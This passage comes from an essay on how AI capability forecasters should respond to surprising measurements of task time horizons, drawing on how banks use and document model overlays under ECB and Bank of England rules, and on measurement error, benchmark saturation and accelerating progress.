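Now suppose that the errors had been 0, 0 and 1.5. All three explanations fit perfectly, and they give very different forecasts.

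| Explanation | Next error, doublings | Forecast, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 0 | 16 |
| Level shift | 1.5 | 45 |
| Trend break, damped | 2.4 | 83 |
| Trend break, straight | 3 | 128 |

The data don't show which explanation is right, so the answer depends on what the forecaster believed before. Adding half of the error gives 27 hours. The next measurement should help a lot, because the outlier, the level shift and the straight trend break predict values 1.5 doublings apart, three times the noise. Anyone who can wait six months before deciding should do so. Otherwise, they should publish a figure such as 27 hours, with a range of 16 to well over 100, and record it as an overlay.

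### What supervisors ask of banks

Banks have a lot of experience with overlays like this. They must set aside money for loans they expect to go bad, and they estimate the amount with models fitted to past defaults. Neither the pandemic nor the energy crisis that followed had a precedent in those data, so banks added overlays to the models' results.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asked 51 of them in 2022 how they were doing this, and asked again a year later. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) found that overlays made up about a quarter of the money set aside against loans that borrowers were still repaying. The share did not fall as data came in, although many people had expected it to.

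The ECB thinks that adding an overlay is better than fitting a model to too little data, which spoils the model, and that ignoring the new risk is worst of all. AI forecasters face the same choice after one surprising result. The ECB's ranking suggests that they should start with an overlay and leave the estimated growth rate alone until they have more data.

The report also shows how overlays can be misused. Banks with higher profits before these provisions had set aside more through overlays, but not more through their models. The ECB takes this as a sign that banks use overlays to smooth their reported earnings. If more profitable banks were simply making riskier loans, the amounts from their models should have been higher too. AI forecasters may likewise want to protect a well-known prediction, and an overlay is the easiest place to do it.

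Some banks used a single overlay to cover many risks, which makes it impossible to tell later which worry was justified. Eli Lifland's allowance for unknown faults in the AI Futures Project's model has the same weakness. About half of the banks also raised their expected losses without reconsidering which loans counted as risky. To avoid a similar mistake, an AI forecaster who raises one forecast should revisit the others that depend on it. In March 2026 Cotra raised her time-horizon forecast sharply but did not change her forecast for fully automated AI research. Both may be right, but she had not written down how they were linked, so others could not check the connection.

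British rules are more specific about paperwork. The *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, come from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The table applies their main requirements to the forecaster whose errors were 0, 0 and 1.5.

| What a bank must do | What the AI forecaster could write |
|---|---|
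| Justify the overlay | The latest AI beat the trend by 1.5 doublings and the cause is unknown |
| Have someone with enough authority approve it | Name of the person who set it, and the date |
| Set out how to calculate it | Half of the latest error |
| Show results with and without it | 27 hours with, 16 without |
| Say when to reduce or remove it | Remove it if the next result is within half a doubling of the old trend |
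| Say when prolonged use triggers a repair | Re-estimate the growth rate if two more results beat the old trend by more than that |

Commercial banks must also treat a recurring overlay as a possible sign of a badly designed model, which was Bernanke's worry about the Bank of England. The rules don't apply to the Bank's own forecasts, but if they did, the persistence overlay the Bank has used since 2023 would probably have triggered a review of its inflation equation.

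AI forecasters should give each overlay an expiry date, although the regulator does not require one, because no supervisor will ask them why an old overlay is still there. Expiry after two further measurements or one year, whichever comes first, would be enough. Renewing the overlay should require a new written reason.

Neither regulator shows that these rules make estimates more accurate. The ECB found that banks with weak practices set aside less money. Banks also improved slowly, even under supervision. Between the two surveys, the share that let overlays affect how they classified loans rose only from 43 to 49 per cent. The case for copying the rules is that they take little effort and leave a record forecasters can later use to check whether their overlays helped.

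### A procedure for AI forecasters

Forecasters should start before any surprise by archiving each forecast, with and without overlays, along with everything that went into it: the starting figure and its source, the growth rate, the definition of the milestone, and any code. They should also record which version of the measurement they used, since a forecast that started from METR's figures before their March 2026 correction could be up to a third of a doubling too high for that reason alone.

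After a miss, the forecaster can use the archive to split the error into parts, as Bank of England staff did when they put actual energy prices into an old forecast. Suppose a forecaster started from a horizon of 5 hours and expected two doublings in a year, which gives 20 hours, then raised the forecast to 24 hours by hand. The evaluator later corrects the starting horizon to 6 hours, and the actual horizon at the end of the year is 48 hours.

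| Source of error | What happened | Size, doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Starting figure was 5, should have been 6 | +0.26 |
| Model | Two doublings forecast, three occurred | +1.00 |
| Overlay | 20 raised to 24 | −0.26 |
| Total | 24 forecast, 48 measured | +1.00 |

The overlay was in the right direction but only about a fifth of the size needed to reach 48. It also happened to offset the error in the starting figure. Without the archive, the forecaster would not know about the overlay or the error.

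The next step is to check the measurement before changing the method. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, for example, was well above trend. In its March note, METR recalculated the figure without the publicly available tasks and got 7 hours 11 minutes. About five AI research tasks accounted for almost all of the difference, and so for most of the surprise. The higher figure may well be fair, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task in general.

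METR's estimate also depends on how it fits the curve. A few odd failures on easy tasks made Opus 4.6's curve shallower, which moved the 50 per cent point to longer tasks. If METR counts every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The mistake that METR corrected in March worked similarly, raising the horizons of strong AIs and lowering those of weak ones, so it would have made progress look faster than it was.

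Errors in the human timings also affect measured time horizons. METR found that most attempts by one person are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and it thinks many of its longest tasks are shorter than listed. Correcting for this might lower the best AIs' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60. By contrast, ErnestScribbler found that counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. These problems affect growth rates less than levels, so forecasters should give more weight to a forecast error that appears as faster growth across several AIs than to one high reading.

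The forecaster should then follow a rule written in advance. For time horizons, it might look like this.

| Errors measured against the archived trend | Response |
|---|---|
| One, less than twice the usual noise | Keep the trend line |
| One, larger | Check the measurement, then add half the error as an overlay with an expiry date |
| Two in a row, same sign, both larger | Estimate a new growth rate and publish a weighted average of the old and new forecasts |
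| Four or five of the same sign and growing, even if small | Replace the growth rate |
| Several large errors of mixed sign | Widen the range |

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. Writing them down early matters more, because it stops forecasters from responding to each miss with whichever explanation requires the least change. The OBR kept its productivity forecast for years by finding a new temporary cause whenever the last one failed.

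Before adopting a new method, forecasters should test it on old data, using only what was known at each date, and count the false alarms as well as the successes. The best tests hold back some of the data. METR's March note compares a dozen ways of fitting the curve by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on those tasks. Giving every AI the same slope predicted best, which suggests that fitting a separate slope to each AI mostly fits noise. But simpler models do not always predict better. Fithian used a similar test to show that a more flexible link between human time and difficulty for AI predicts better than METR's straight line.

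The last step is review by someone with no stake in the answer. British rules require banks to have their models assessed by people who did not build them. Similar review would have been useful for the most closely watched AI forecasts. Cotra now works at METR, so she is forecasting a number that her employer publishes. That is a good reason for somebody else to score her forecasts as well, though not a reason to doubt them, and she has scored them harshly herself.

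### Few measurements and a measure that wears out

Castle and colleagues could detect breaks in two months because monthly prices contain little noise. In the invented example, the trend break adds half a doubling every six months, about as much as the noise in one measurement. In Castle and colleagues' simulations, a break of that size took four or five observations to detect, which would mean at least two years in the example.

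AI forecasters can't wait that long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, while the OBR's productivity forecasts missed by a few per cent a year at most. Under the rule above, forecasters therefore make a partial change after the first or second large error. They can also get more data by measuring every leading company's AIs, including those that don't set a record. These extra results add less information than the same number of independent results would, because a flaw in the tasks affects them all.

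The measure may also stop working. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how people used to rely on low benchmark scores to show that AI could not do something. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and was nearly saturated by early 2026, so a forecaster could mistake a failure of the measure for a surprise in AI capabilities.

Forecasters should say in advance when they will stop trusting a measure. For a time horizon, this might be when the best AI solves half of the longest tasks. When the evaluator replaces the tasks, it should run several older AIs on both the old and new tasks. Forecasters can then convert old forecasts to the new scale, much as statisticians link two versions of a price index.

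A new measure can also test different abilities. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A surprise on such tasks is weaker evidence about work that needs judgement. Consistent with this, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon, based on real research work, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. A forecaster who uses both measures should record their errors separately and not let a miss on one automatically change the forecast of the other.

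### Nobody in charge

The Bank of England and the OBR have permanent staff, and the Bank has an evaluation office. AI forecasters are mostly small groups and individuals who change jobs. Some run out of money or lose interest, and nobody can require them to archive their work.

Forecasters don't need a large institution to follow this procedure. The Prudential Regulation Authority lets smaller banks keep simpler records, and a lone forecaster could manage with a public spreadsheet and a page of rules. Outsiders can also do the review. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both checked METR's work, and titotal found faults in the *AI 2027* model. ErnestScribbler published his code and asked METR for data that would settle one remaining question.

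But volunteers choose what interests them, and nobody is responsible for scoring the dull forecasts or revisiting an overlay three years later. Funders of AI forecasting could fix this cheaply by paying for a shared archive and a yearly review and making both a condition of their grants.

### Fitting the last surprise

A forecaster who changes methods after every miss may end up with a method that would have predicted the last surprise but is no better at predicting the next one. This happened to the OECD when it treated the pandemic like the 2008 financial crisis.

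The growth of time horizons presents the same danger. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR expanded its task suite in early 2026, calculates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to AI companies rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning. It says growth should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the companies' total computing power, probably in 2026 or 2027.

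By late November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown, but one could still come in 2027. Forecasts for November 2027 that start from about 40 hours vary widely with the assumed growth rate.

| Growth rate | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|
| Threefold, the old rate | 120 hours |
| About 5.5-fold, halfway between them in doublings | 220 hours |
| Tenfold, the recent rate | 400 hours |

The recent rate has lasted too long to be an outlier, so a forecaster should give it most of the weight. The post's explanation can be tested. If reinforcement learning's share of computing power levels off but horizons keep growing tenfold, the explanation was wrong and the forecaster should drop the old rate. If growth slows instead, the forecaster already has a reason to lower the forecast and need not treat the slowdown as another surprise.

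### Progress that speeds itself up

All of these methods assume that a series grows at a steady rate between breaks. If AI speeds up AI research, growth may keep accelerating, and each newly fitted trend would soon be out of date.

Past measurements are a poor way to tell whether growth is accelerating. A forecaster has to compare two successive changes, which takes three measurements and counts the middle one twice. If each measurement has noise of half a doubling, the comparison has noise of about 1.2 doublings. The table shows what this means for a horizon that starts at 40 hours and takes 3.6 months to double. In one case the doubling time stays the same, and in the other each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

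| Months from now | Constant doubling time, hours | Shrinking doubling time, hours | Gap, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 | 133 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 403 | 576 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 1,280 | 3,820 | 1.6 |

After a year, the gap between them is no larger than the noise in one measurement. By the time measurements clearly favour one, the horizon has passed a thousand hours and the forecast is no longer much use.

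Forecasters therefore need direct evidence of how much AI contributes to research, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so outside forecasters who adopt METR's conclusion can't recalculate it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

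The best response is to publish both paths with a probability for each. The forecaster should also name the evidence that would change those probabilities, such as a second METR study or a similar study of another company, and say by how much. The probabilities would let others score the forecast later, which they can't do with the Bank of England's three scenarios of April 2026. The biological-risk surveys suggest that people revise their forecasts less than they said they would once the evidence arrives, so someone else should hold the forecaster to the stated revision.
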